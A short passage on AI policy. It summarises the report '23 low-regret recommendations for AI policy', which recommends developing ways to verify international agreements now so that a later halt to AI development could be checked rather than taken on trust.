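Some preparations impose so little burden that they are worthwhile whether or not one supports a halt. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are not certain that the benefits of slowing AI outweigh the disadvantages. They think any intervention should target only work that could lead to "serious and irreversible harms", and should impose little burden or bring clear benefits even if the danger proves unlikely. They still recommend starting now to develop better ways to verify agreements. Without them, a government that later decided it needed a halt would have to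 ask its rivals to trust that it was complying.
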